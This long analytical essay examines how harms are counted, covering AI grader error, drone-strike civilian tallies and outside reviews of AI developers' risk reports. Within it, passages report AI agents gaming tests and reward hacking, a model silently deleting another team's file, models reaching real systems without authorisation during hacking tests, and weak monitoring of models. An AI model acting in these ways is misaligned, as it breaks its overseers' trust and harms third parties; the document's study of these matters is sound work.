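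Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This works well on Gao's data, where it corrects the classifier's 53 per cent to 44. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If the same classifier scored a model that gave harmful answers 5 per cent of the time, it would flag about 20 per cent of the answers, and multiplying by the old precision would give 17 per cent. The longer formula would give the correct 5 per cent if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

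A grader's error rates may differ from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time, and a grader that judges 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. The grader can still rate 60 per cent of one system's answers as harmful and 46 per cent of the other's, if it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. They also cite a real case, in which graders often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that testers justify any decision to use one set of error rates for several models. This seems right, especially when the models' scores are close.

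### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The tracker gives 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

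Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the model should respect. In one example, a model had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Another tester might have classed this as carelessness rather than cheating.

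The percentages are also easy to misread. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheated in each scenario, then averages those shares over 25 scenarios. Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, which is impossible because one scenario in 25 is 4 per cent. A model could score 0.8 per cent by cheating in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the others. The lowest scores may therefore depend on very few runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Luck could therefore partly explain the order of the leading models, though not the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

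Grader error probably doesn't explain that gap either. If the grader wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, a model that never cheated would still score about 5 per cent. Astra's score suggests that the grader wrongly flagged no more than about 1 per cent of its honest runs. A grader that missed most cheating also could not have flagged 62.8 per cent of another model's runs. If the grader performed about equally well on all the models, the 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon includes few false alarms, and the true rate is more likely to be slightly above that figure than below it. The main doubt is whether Astra cheats in subtler ways that the grader tends to miss.

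Comparing these figures with another tester's is much harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in hacking exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden code inside a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts runs in which a model attempted to cheat, whether or not it succeeded, and reports that every model it analysed did so at least some of the time. An AI monitor graded the runs and may have missed some attempts, so AISI describes the rates as minimums. NIST, the US standards institute, reports successful cheating in logs that its staff had collected for other purposes, and people confirmed each case. NIST's rule would usually give a lower rate than AISI's if both were applied to the same logs. A model with a rate of 5 per cent from one tester and 20 per cent from another might therefore have behaved the same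 way in both tests.

It might also have behaved very differently, because cheating depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and they had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did. Two testers with perfect graders could therefore publish cheating rates of 33 and 94 per cent for the same models. To compare Gray Swan's rates with anyone else's, a reader would need to know the tasks, the instructions, what the model could see, and whether failed attempts counted.

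Testers can detect some kinds of cheating without relying on a grader's opinion. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into a set of computing tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model takes one. This provides ground truth that the drone trackers could not have had. However, it covers only the planted cheats, and a model that found a different one might go undetected.

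### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Testers often have several graders and no human labels to check them against. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for this case. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each answer as correct and calculates how often each grader differs from it. It then recalculates how likely each answer is to be harmful, giving more weight to the graders that seem more accurate. It repeats the two calculations until the figures stop changing.

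A tester can sometimes estimate how accurate graders are from how often they agree, without knowing which grades are correct. Suppose three graders are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, are equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, and make unrelated mistakes. The first and second will agree on 74 per cent of answers, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. If all three are better than chance, only those accuracies produce these agreement rates, so the tester can work backwards from the rates to the accuracies.

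But the method assumes that, among items with the same true answer, graders make mistakes independently. Suppose the tester replaces the 80 per cent grader with a second copy of the 70 per cent one. The two copies always agree, and each agrees with the best grader 66 per cent of the time. The method would rate both copies as 100 per cent accurate and the best grader as 66 per cent accurate. If someone had applied it to newspaper reports of drone strikes, the outlets that repeated the same anonymous official's claims would probably have looked the most reliable.

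AI graders are rarely exact copies, but they do share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they have training data, model families and later training in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect by asking nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with this formula:

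effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The average correlation between the graders' errors was 0.39, so the nine graders provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent graders of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Choosing models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

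Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the panel's apparent errors may have been reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes. The result was similar when the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

The Dawid-Skene method helped little. On the main set of items it was right 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another set and about the same on two more. Kohli also tried weighting the graders by their known accuracy, but this hardly changed the result, since no weighting can correct a mistake that nearly all the graders make.

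### Majority vote or a range

Despite these results, majority voting can work reasonably well. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that handle sound and video, used the majority verdict of five AI graders. On a sample of 500 answers, it matched the majority verdict of three people 92.2 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed 24 of the 39 disagreements about harm to borderline severity, ten to cultural context and five to clear mistakes by the AI graders. Voting also gives each model a single score, and if testers choose the graders in advance, they can't pick whichever grader gives the result they want.

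A majority vote discards harms that only a minority of graders noticed. If Gao's three general-purpose graders voted, an answer would need two votes to count as harmful, so at least one would have to come from a Qwen model. The two Qwen models together caught at most 63 of the 270 harmful answers. The vote would therefore have caught no more than 23 per cent, although Phi-3.5-mini alone caught 65 per cent. New America's two-source rule similarly excluded deaths that only one reporter had learned of.

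Testers could instead publish a range, from the share of answers that every grader flagged to the share that at least one did. This resembles the Bureau's 0-X rule and has similar drawbacks. For Gao's four graders, the range would run from 3 per cent or less to 53 per cent or more. It would include the human figure of 45 per cent but be almost useless for choosing between models. Such a range could also miss the true rate. Schwinn and colleagues found that for some kinds of request the graders agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

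I would combine the two approaches by using the graders to decide which answers people should read.

Because the answers are saved, testers can send the disputed ones to human readers. The Bureau could only occasionally check a disputed strike by sending someone to Waziristan. People should also read a random sample of the answers that every grader cleared, since the graders may all miss the same problems.

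Suppose five AI graders score 1,000 answers. At least one grader flags 120 of them, and all five clear the other 880. People read the 120 and judge 60 harmful and 45 harmless, but cannot agree about 15. They also read 220 of the 880 and find two harmful answers, which suggests about eight among the 880. The estimate is then 68 to 83 harmful answers, or 6.8 to 8.3 per cent. The width of this range comes from the 15 disputed answers, so a more accurate AI grader would not narrow it. The testers would have to state the sampling error separately, because two harmful answers in 220 are compatible with anything from two to nearly 30 in the full 880.

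## Whether secret evidence makes a count more accurate

US officials defended their low count of civilian deaths by citing video, informants and intercepted calls that no newspaper had. Critics replied that the CIA was judging its own work. Both arguments can be partly tested because some of the secret records later became public. In 2013 and 2014 journalists obtained classified US intelligence reports and a list that Pakistani officials had kept for their own use. In 2015 the White House admitted that a strike had killed two hostages and partly explained how it had found out.

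### The CIA's figures

In *Obama's drone war kills 'others,' not just al Qaida leaders* (April 2013), Jonathan Landay of the news agency McClatchy described top-secret US reports on most of the strikes in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008 and from 2010 to 2011. The article gives the most detail for the 12 months to September 2011. The reports estimated that drones had killed up to 482 people in that time, and listed one civilian death. Analysts had "assessed" at least 265 of the dead, or 55 per cent, as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists rather than senior al-Qaeda leaders.

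Intelligence analysts use the word "assessed" for any judgement, however strong the evidence behind it, so the word does not by itself imply weak evidence. But Landay also found cases in which the CIA had killed people who were only suspected of belonging to an armed group, or who "probably" did.

Two months later NBC News reviewed classified files on 114 strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan between September 2010 and October 2011. *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (Engel and Windrem, 2013) reports that the files listed about 600 dead, again including only one civilian, the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader. In 26 of the strikes, which caused about a quarter of the deaths, the CIA could not determine which group the dead belonged to and described them only as "other militants".

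NBC's review does not independently confirm McClatchy's. Zenko, in *Refining the Obama Administration’s Drone Strike Narrative*, writes that NBC had apparently seen some of the same documents. The one civilian in each review may be the same person.

A count of one civilian is not credible for this period. Even the Long War Journal, which was sympathetic to the campaign, counted 30 civilian deaths in 2011, most at Datta Khel that March. The CIA listed everyone killed there as "other militants". The Bureau had sent US officials its list of 45 civilians killed in 2010 and 2011, but Woods and Serle (2013) found that none of those deaths seemed to appear in the records McClatchy had obtained.

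The CIA's default category probably explains much of this. Current and former officials told Engel and Windrem that the agency counted a dead person as a combatant unless a "preponderance of evidence" after the strike showed that the person was a civilian. The government's 2016 release described the opposite rule, so the practice may have changed by then. Under the earlier rule, good surveillance did little to correct the count. If a drone filmed a group of men for a week and analysts learned nothing about who they were, the agency still counted the men as combatants.

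The label "other militants" may still have been right much of the time. Half a dozen current and former officials told NBC that signature strikes generally killed combatants. AP's field work on ten strikes also found that most of the dead were militants, but more than a quarter were not, which is a far higher share than one in 600.

The CIA was at least slightly more candid in its private records than in its public claims. According to Landay, the one civilian in the McClatchy files died in North Waziristan on 22 April 2011. Woods and Serle note that an anonymous official told CNN at the time that there was no evidence that the strike had killed civilians, and that two months later John Brennan made his claim of zero civilian deaths.

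The CIA's figure of one was probably still too low. AP and the Bureau both sent investigators, and Woods and Serle write that each confirmed civilian deaths, including those of women and children. This appears to be the strike at Spinwan, for which the Bureau's 2011 list included only one civilian, a 12-year-old boy. If the CIA's one civilian was the woman NBC described, the agency missed at least one child on either account.

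The files also show how a drone's video could mislead the people watching it. On 18 February 2010 CIA operators filmed a funeral that they expected Badruddin Haqqani, the Haqqani network's second-in-command, to attend. They picked out a man whom other mourners greeted with deference, and fired at his car after he left. He was Badruddin's younger brother, Mohammad. Friends told reporters that Mohammad was a religious student who had nothing to do with terrorism, while the CIA reported that he was an active member of the network but not a leader. The strike also killed at least one other person in the car, whom the report did not identify.

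### Pakistan's secret lists

Pakistani officials had a secret count that was much higher. In July 2013 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published a 12-page list that officials had compiled for the civilian administration of the tribal areas. According to the Bureau's *Leaked Pakistani report confirms high civilian death toll in CIA drone strikes* (2013), the officials had recorded 746 deaths in 75 strikes between 2006 and October 2009, at least 147 of them civilians, including 94 children. Airwars' *US officials attack ‘far from authoritative’ leaked drone report* (2013) puts the possible number of civilians on the list as high as 220.

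Officials recorded 80 children and one man killed in the 2006 attack on the school in Bajaur, all civilians. They make up more than half of the civilian deaths on the list. Without that strike, the list would show 665 dead, including 66 civilians (about 10 per cent) and 14 children. The officials probably recorded 80 children, rather than the 69 named in the press, because they counted some older students.

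According to the Bureau's article, republished by Common Dreams, the information came from the staff of each district's Political Agent, the government's senior official there. They collected reports from the tribal police and from paid informants in the villages. Rauf Khan Khattak, a former Political Agent, thought the figures were reasonably accurate because nobody would gain by falsifying a document the public would never see.

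That is a good reason to doubt that the list was propaganda, particularly since Pakistan's army was still publicly claiming that only militants had died at Bajaur. It gives less reason to trust every entry, because officials may also write what their superiors want to read. US officials objected that the list relied on "indirect input from a loose network" of contacts and partly on mistaken news reports. The objection about indirect sources is fair, though the CIA used informants too. Mistaken news reports cannot explain the whole list, because on four occasions officials recorded civilian deaths where the press had reported none.

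In January 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published a longer version of the leaked official list, covering more than 330 strikes up to September 2013. Its report, *Leaked official document records 330 drone strikes in Pakistan* (2014), compares the list with the Bureau's own data. Both totals exclude 2007, which is missing from the list. The officials recorded 2,217 deaths and the Bureau at least 2,371, a difference of about 6 per cent. The officials counted about 200 civilian deaths, less than half of the Bureau's minimum.

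Nearly all of that gap comes from the later years. Up to the end of 2008, officials recorded at least 138 civilians among 353 dead, or 39 per cent. From 2009 they recorded only about 60 among some 1,860, or 3 per cent, including 41 "local tribesmen" killed in 2011. Civilian deaths had not fallen nearly that fast. Only seven of the 294 official entries from 2009 onwards mention civilian victims, whereas the Bureau listed 53 strikes over the same period for which several credible sources reported at least one civilian death.

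A former official told the Bureau that the agents found it very hard to tell whether a dead man was a militant, so they began recording the dead as "local" or "non-local" instead. A second source said that the word "civilian" had proved too vague and that dropping it helped to avoid controversy. The change makes some sense, because villagers usually know where a man came from even if they don't know whether he fought. But the new categories are a poor substitute for the old ones, because a "local" might be a Taliban fighter and a "non-local" might be a labourer from another part of Pakistan.

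The new categories also cannot explain why officials left out deaths they had no doubt about. In October 2012 a missile killed Mamana Bibi, 67, in a field near her grandchildren. The list records one death but does not mention a woman or the injured children. Yet Amnesty International found that the Political Agent had given the family $100 for medical treatment, so the local administration knew about them.

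Other explanations are possible. The staff who compiled the list may have changed, and agents may have struggled to keep up as strikes became more frequent. Agents filed their reports within a day and did not update them, so several entries still have the note "Details are awaited". Chris Woods said a former Pakistani minister had suggested that local officials came under pressure to play down civilian deaths after Barack Obama's election. Officials last described the dead as civilians after a strike on 23 January 2009, three days into Obama's presidency, which fits that suggestion. But strikes had also increased sharply in the months before, so the timing isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

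Other parts of Pakistan's government gave very different totals, though they too had access to information that outsiders lacked. In October 2013, months after the foreign ministry told the United Nations that at least 400 civilians had died, the defence ministry said that 67 had died since 2008, then withdrew the figure. A judge in Peshawar, citing the authorities in the tribal areas, put civilian deaths in North and South Waziristan between 2007 and 2012 at 1,429.

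### Where the American and Pakistani accounts conflict

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Leaked Pakistani document contradicts US accounts of drone strikes* highlights three strikes for which American officials had given their own accounts. The table adds the CIA's entry for Datta Khel, from NBC's files.

| Strike | American account | Pakistani list | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khushali, 6 December 2010 | Two strikes, one on a car; only militants killed | Missile hit a shop | CNN: two civilians killed in a shop |
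| Datta Khel, 17 March 2011 | 20–22 "other militants" | 41 dead, feared to be all local tribesmen | AP: 42 dead, 38 of them civilians or tribal police |
| Attack on Abu Yahya al-Libi, June 2012 | Video showed one man killed | 10 dead | Amnesty International: 10–16 dead, six of them civilian rescuers |

Al-Libi was al-Qaeda's second-in-command. Congressional aides told the Los Angeles Times that the CIA had shown politicians a video of the strike that showed only him dying. Amnesty International and the Bureau both found that there were three strikes in a row, including one on people who had come to help the wounded. A video of just one strike could accurately show a single death. The CIA called the suggestion that politicians had seen only part of the footage "baseless", but it did not explain the other bodies.

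In all three cases, the Pakistani list is closer to what reporters and investigators found. The cases show that politicians can watch the secret evidence and still believe the wrong death toll, even though officials cited this kind of oversight as a reason to trust the CIA. They are not evidence of how often the CIA was wrong, because the Bureau chose these strikes for their conflicting accounts.

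The leaked records were much better on when and where a strike had happened. Pakistani officials noted exact times and villages, and often the owner of the house, which helped researchers check witnesses' accounts. Their records also confirmed the location of a September 2008 strike previously known only from an allusion in a US intelligence document. The American files revealed the strike of May 2007 that no tally had recorded. They also show that in 2006 the CIA asked Pakistan's intelligence service to approve seven strikes, and the service approved five. The Bureau knew of three that year and New America of two, so both may have missed some, although the CIA may not have carried out every approved strike.

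The American files also contained better information about the targets than the Pakistani list did. Landay found that 43 of the 95 strikes in the year to September 2011 had hit groups other than al-Qaeda, such as the Haqqani network and the Pakistani Taliban. American officials had said that they authorised strikes only against senior leaders of al-Qaeda and its allies who were plotting attacks on Americans. Landay could disprove that because he saw the CIA's descriptions of the people it attacked, as well as its totals. The Pakistani list would not have helped him, because Pakistani officials almost never noted a dead man's name or group. They did not do so even for Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, whom a drone killed in August 2009. Like Landay, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used withheld material when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about its models in 2026.

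### The strike that killed two hostages

On 15 January 2015, a drone strike near the Afghan border killed the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto, whom al-Qaeda had held for years. Nobody outside the group knew they were dead. The public record for that day shows how the strike was counted when every available report about it was wrong.

Roggio (2015), in *US drones kill 2 ‘Uzbeks’ in South Waziristan*, recorded seven dead "militants" that day. The News' *Nine militants killed, five injured in US drone strike* (2015) reported nine dead in an attack in North Waziristan, but noted that some reports placed it in South Waziristan. CRSS's *US drone war*, a reprint of the Bureau's annual summary, gives the Bureau's running total of civilian deaths in Pakistan as 416 to 959 at the end of December. The Bureau's next monthly report, preserved by Airwars,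 gives the same range for the end of January.

The hostages' deaths did not raise even the Bureau's upper figure, because the 0-X rule could not include deaths that nobody had reported. A researcher would have been wrong to treat that figure as the most civilians who could have died.

The government had far more information, and it was wrong too. In *Remarks on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto* (2015), Obama said that after "hundreds of hours of surveillance" his officials had believed no civilians were in the compound. One official later told the Bureau that officials had been nearly certain no hostages or US citizens were there. But the strike killed two hostages, one of them American, and Ahmed Farouq, an al-Qaeda leader who was also a US citizen. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein* (2015), the CIA had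 not been aiming at Farouq and did not know he was there.

More hours of video might not have helped. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim’s family* notes reports that the hostages were held underground. An Italian autopsy found no blast wounds on Lo Porto, which suggests that he suffocated. His family's lawyer doubted that the men could have stayed underground for a month unseen, and an official admitted that the surveillance had been "near-persistent" but not constant. The CIA may also have missed an earlier chance. Airwars cites a Washington Post report that the agency had spotted a Western hostage in Pakistan a year before the strike and had not kept watching.

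After the strike, the surveillance did show that something was wrong. US officials told AP that they had expected to kill four al-Qaeda leaders but later learned of six burials. Separate intelligence then suggested that Weinstein was dead, but not how or where he had died. Investigators reviewed intercepted messages and interviewed people in Pakistan, but did not conclude until April that he and Lo Porto had died in the January strike.

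The government deserves credit for disclosing these deaths. No reporter had discovered them, and perhaps no one outside the government could have. Obama declassified the operation and apologised, although silence would have been easier. The Bureau then changed its entry to two civilians among five to seven dead, and cited Obama as its source.

But it took an exceptional effort to identify two people. The American and Italian governments had been looking for these men for years, so investigators had a reason to ask who was in the extra graves. If the CIA had killed a cook and a driver from a nearby village, it would have had much less reason to spend three months identifying them. Under the rule that officials described to NBC, it would have kept counting them as combatants.

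The official reviews did not cover whether the CIA often made this kind of mistake. Analysts examined the operation twice, and US officials told Lo Porto's family that everyone had followed the guidelines. That may well be true, but then the CIA could follow all its rules and still be wrong about who was in a building.

Even in its admission, the White House gave the strike's location only as the "border region". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism now lists two strikes in Pakistan on 15 January and records the hostages' deaths under the one in North Waziristan. Al-Qaeda's South Asian branch had announced Farouq's death shortly before the admission, and the Long War Journal's *US killed AQIS deputy emir, shura member in January drone strikes* (2015) linked him to the strike in South Waziristan. If he died with the hostages, as the White House said, the Bureau and the Long War Journal place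 the same deaths in different districts.

### Iraq and Syria

The air war against Islamic State allows a larger test. From 2014 a US-led coalition carried out tens of thousands of air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars compiled local reports of civilians killed. The coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated about 8,000 to 13,000. Both assessed individual incidents, and once Islamic State had lost its territory, investigators could visit many of the sites, which was rarely possible in Waziristan.

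For *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and checked locations with the coalition. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, compared with about one in 157 in Iraq by the coalition's own count. The places they visited may not have been typical, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of about 31 times.

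Their work does not show that Airwars' total is right, since Airwars also relied on reports it could not always verify. The better evidence against the coalition's count is that it changed when outsiders supplied information. By mid-2018 the coalition had acknowledged only 23 civilian deaths from its attack on the Syrian city of Raqqa the year before. Amnesty International researchers interviewed survivors in the ruins, and the organization published their findings. Within two months the coalition accepted responsibility for 77 more deaths.

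## Outside checks on AI developers' own findings

Amnesty International's researchers could walk through the ruins of Raqqa without the coalition's permission, but anyone checking an AI developer's account of its models usually needs the developer's permission, because most of the evidence is on the company's computers. The developer also decides what counts as a problem and how much to publish. Since 2025 a few companies have let outsiders see some of their records, and three US states have passed laws that require some disclosure.

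### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of mid-July. Its longest argument is about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

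Anthropic supported the rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argued that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop the harm from milder misalignment. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

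The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

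METR's reason for agreeing matters a lot because developers are working hardest to increase capabilities. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. A finding of low risk is also only modestly reassuring if the same methods might have produced it when the risk was high.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, the systems that check what its models do inside the company, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason, leaving them out made a safeguard look better than it was. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this and still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is.

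Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its records but not the records themselves. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. It sent comments, and METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology but kept all its conclusions. The veto power still matters when reading METR's reviews as a series, because readers might never learn of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

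### What METR found in other reviews

METR began this work with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. A later review covered Anthropic's survey of how its staff used its models, which Anthropic had offered as evidence that the models could not yet automate research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative, treating "negative" as the default category for missing data. METR considered the survey too small, so even one answer could matter.

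METR also agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

The clearest difference between a public and a private version concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and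 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so a fact-checker with only the published text would have found nothing wrong. But a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

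METR had much better access for this work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risk.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore learned METR's conclusions and roughly what was missing, but could not check whether the evidence supported them.

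### Incidents that the first search missed

A developer can have complete records without knowing what is in them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

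Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while collecting records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Preparing for the outside review therefore improved the count before METR had reported anything.

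Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude then examined the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search. A method that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The known cases may also be the easiest to spot, and Claude might overlook behaviour that it would not consider wrong in itself.

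People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems but leaves open whether they should have noticed and stopped.

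Outsiders are in a stronger position when they produce the records themselves. The UK's AISI ran its own hacking test on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the conditions were so unusual. AISI published its findings in August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. Because AISI ran the test, people outside Anthropic had the transcripts and could disagree with the company's reading of them.

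### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Tests like AISI's can't show what happens in private conversations, for which the developer is often the only source. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress, two months after the parents of Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder converted them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

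| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

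To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It warned that small differences in method could change the results a lot, and that its system could not catch a useful share of the real cases without some false alarms.

If the 0.15 per cent is simply the share of users that the system flagged, even a small error rate could change the estimate substantially. If the system caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms, and the real number would be about 400,000 a week. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the real number would be 2.4 million. In both cases the system would have been right about more than 99.8 per cent of users. OpenAI's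 post does not give the system's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

The post reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. They were not judging whether users were suicidal or psychotic, so their agreement is no evidence for the estimates in the table. The agreement is also only moderate, since two people who each approved half of the responses at random would agree 50 per cent of the time.

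The disagreement among clinicians affects OpenAI's other main claim, that its new model responded better. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses and found that the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses than an older model, GPT-4o. Random disagreement among the raters would be more likely to hide such a large difference than to create it. The automated scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's software rated the new model 91 per cent compliant on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Because clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of responses, the 91 per cent mostly measures how well the model followed OpenAI's own definition of a good answer.

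An outsider would need access to conversations to check the estimates. A random sample of 100,000 users should include about 150 with explicit signs of suicidal planning, give or take about 24 by chance. Clinicians would have to read the private messages of everyone in the sample without their consent. They could read far fewer people's messages by sampling separately from the users the system had flagged and those it had cleared, but the sample of cleared users would still have to be large, because even a tiny miss rate among 800 million people would mean many missed cases.

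OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because it keeps changing its definitions and methods. A lower figure in a later year might mean that fewer users were in distress, or only that OpenAI had defined distress more narrowly.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

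- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

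A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

This definition is narrow. The incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified, because no deaths or injuries were reported and the models do not seem to have deceived Anthropic. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify either, unless a court decided that the developer had lost control of the model. The definition also would not cover a figure like OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. Much of what the public knows about these problems comes from voluntary disclosures and lawsuits.

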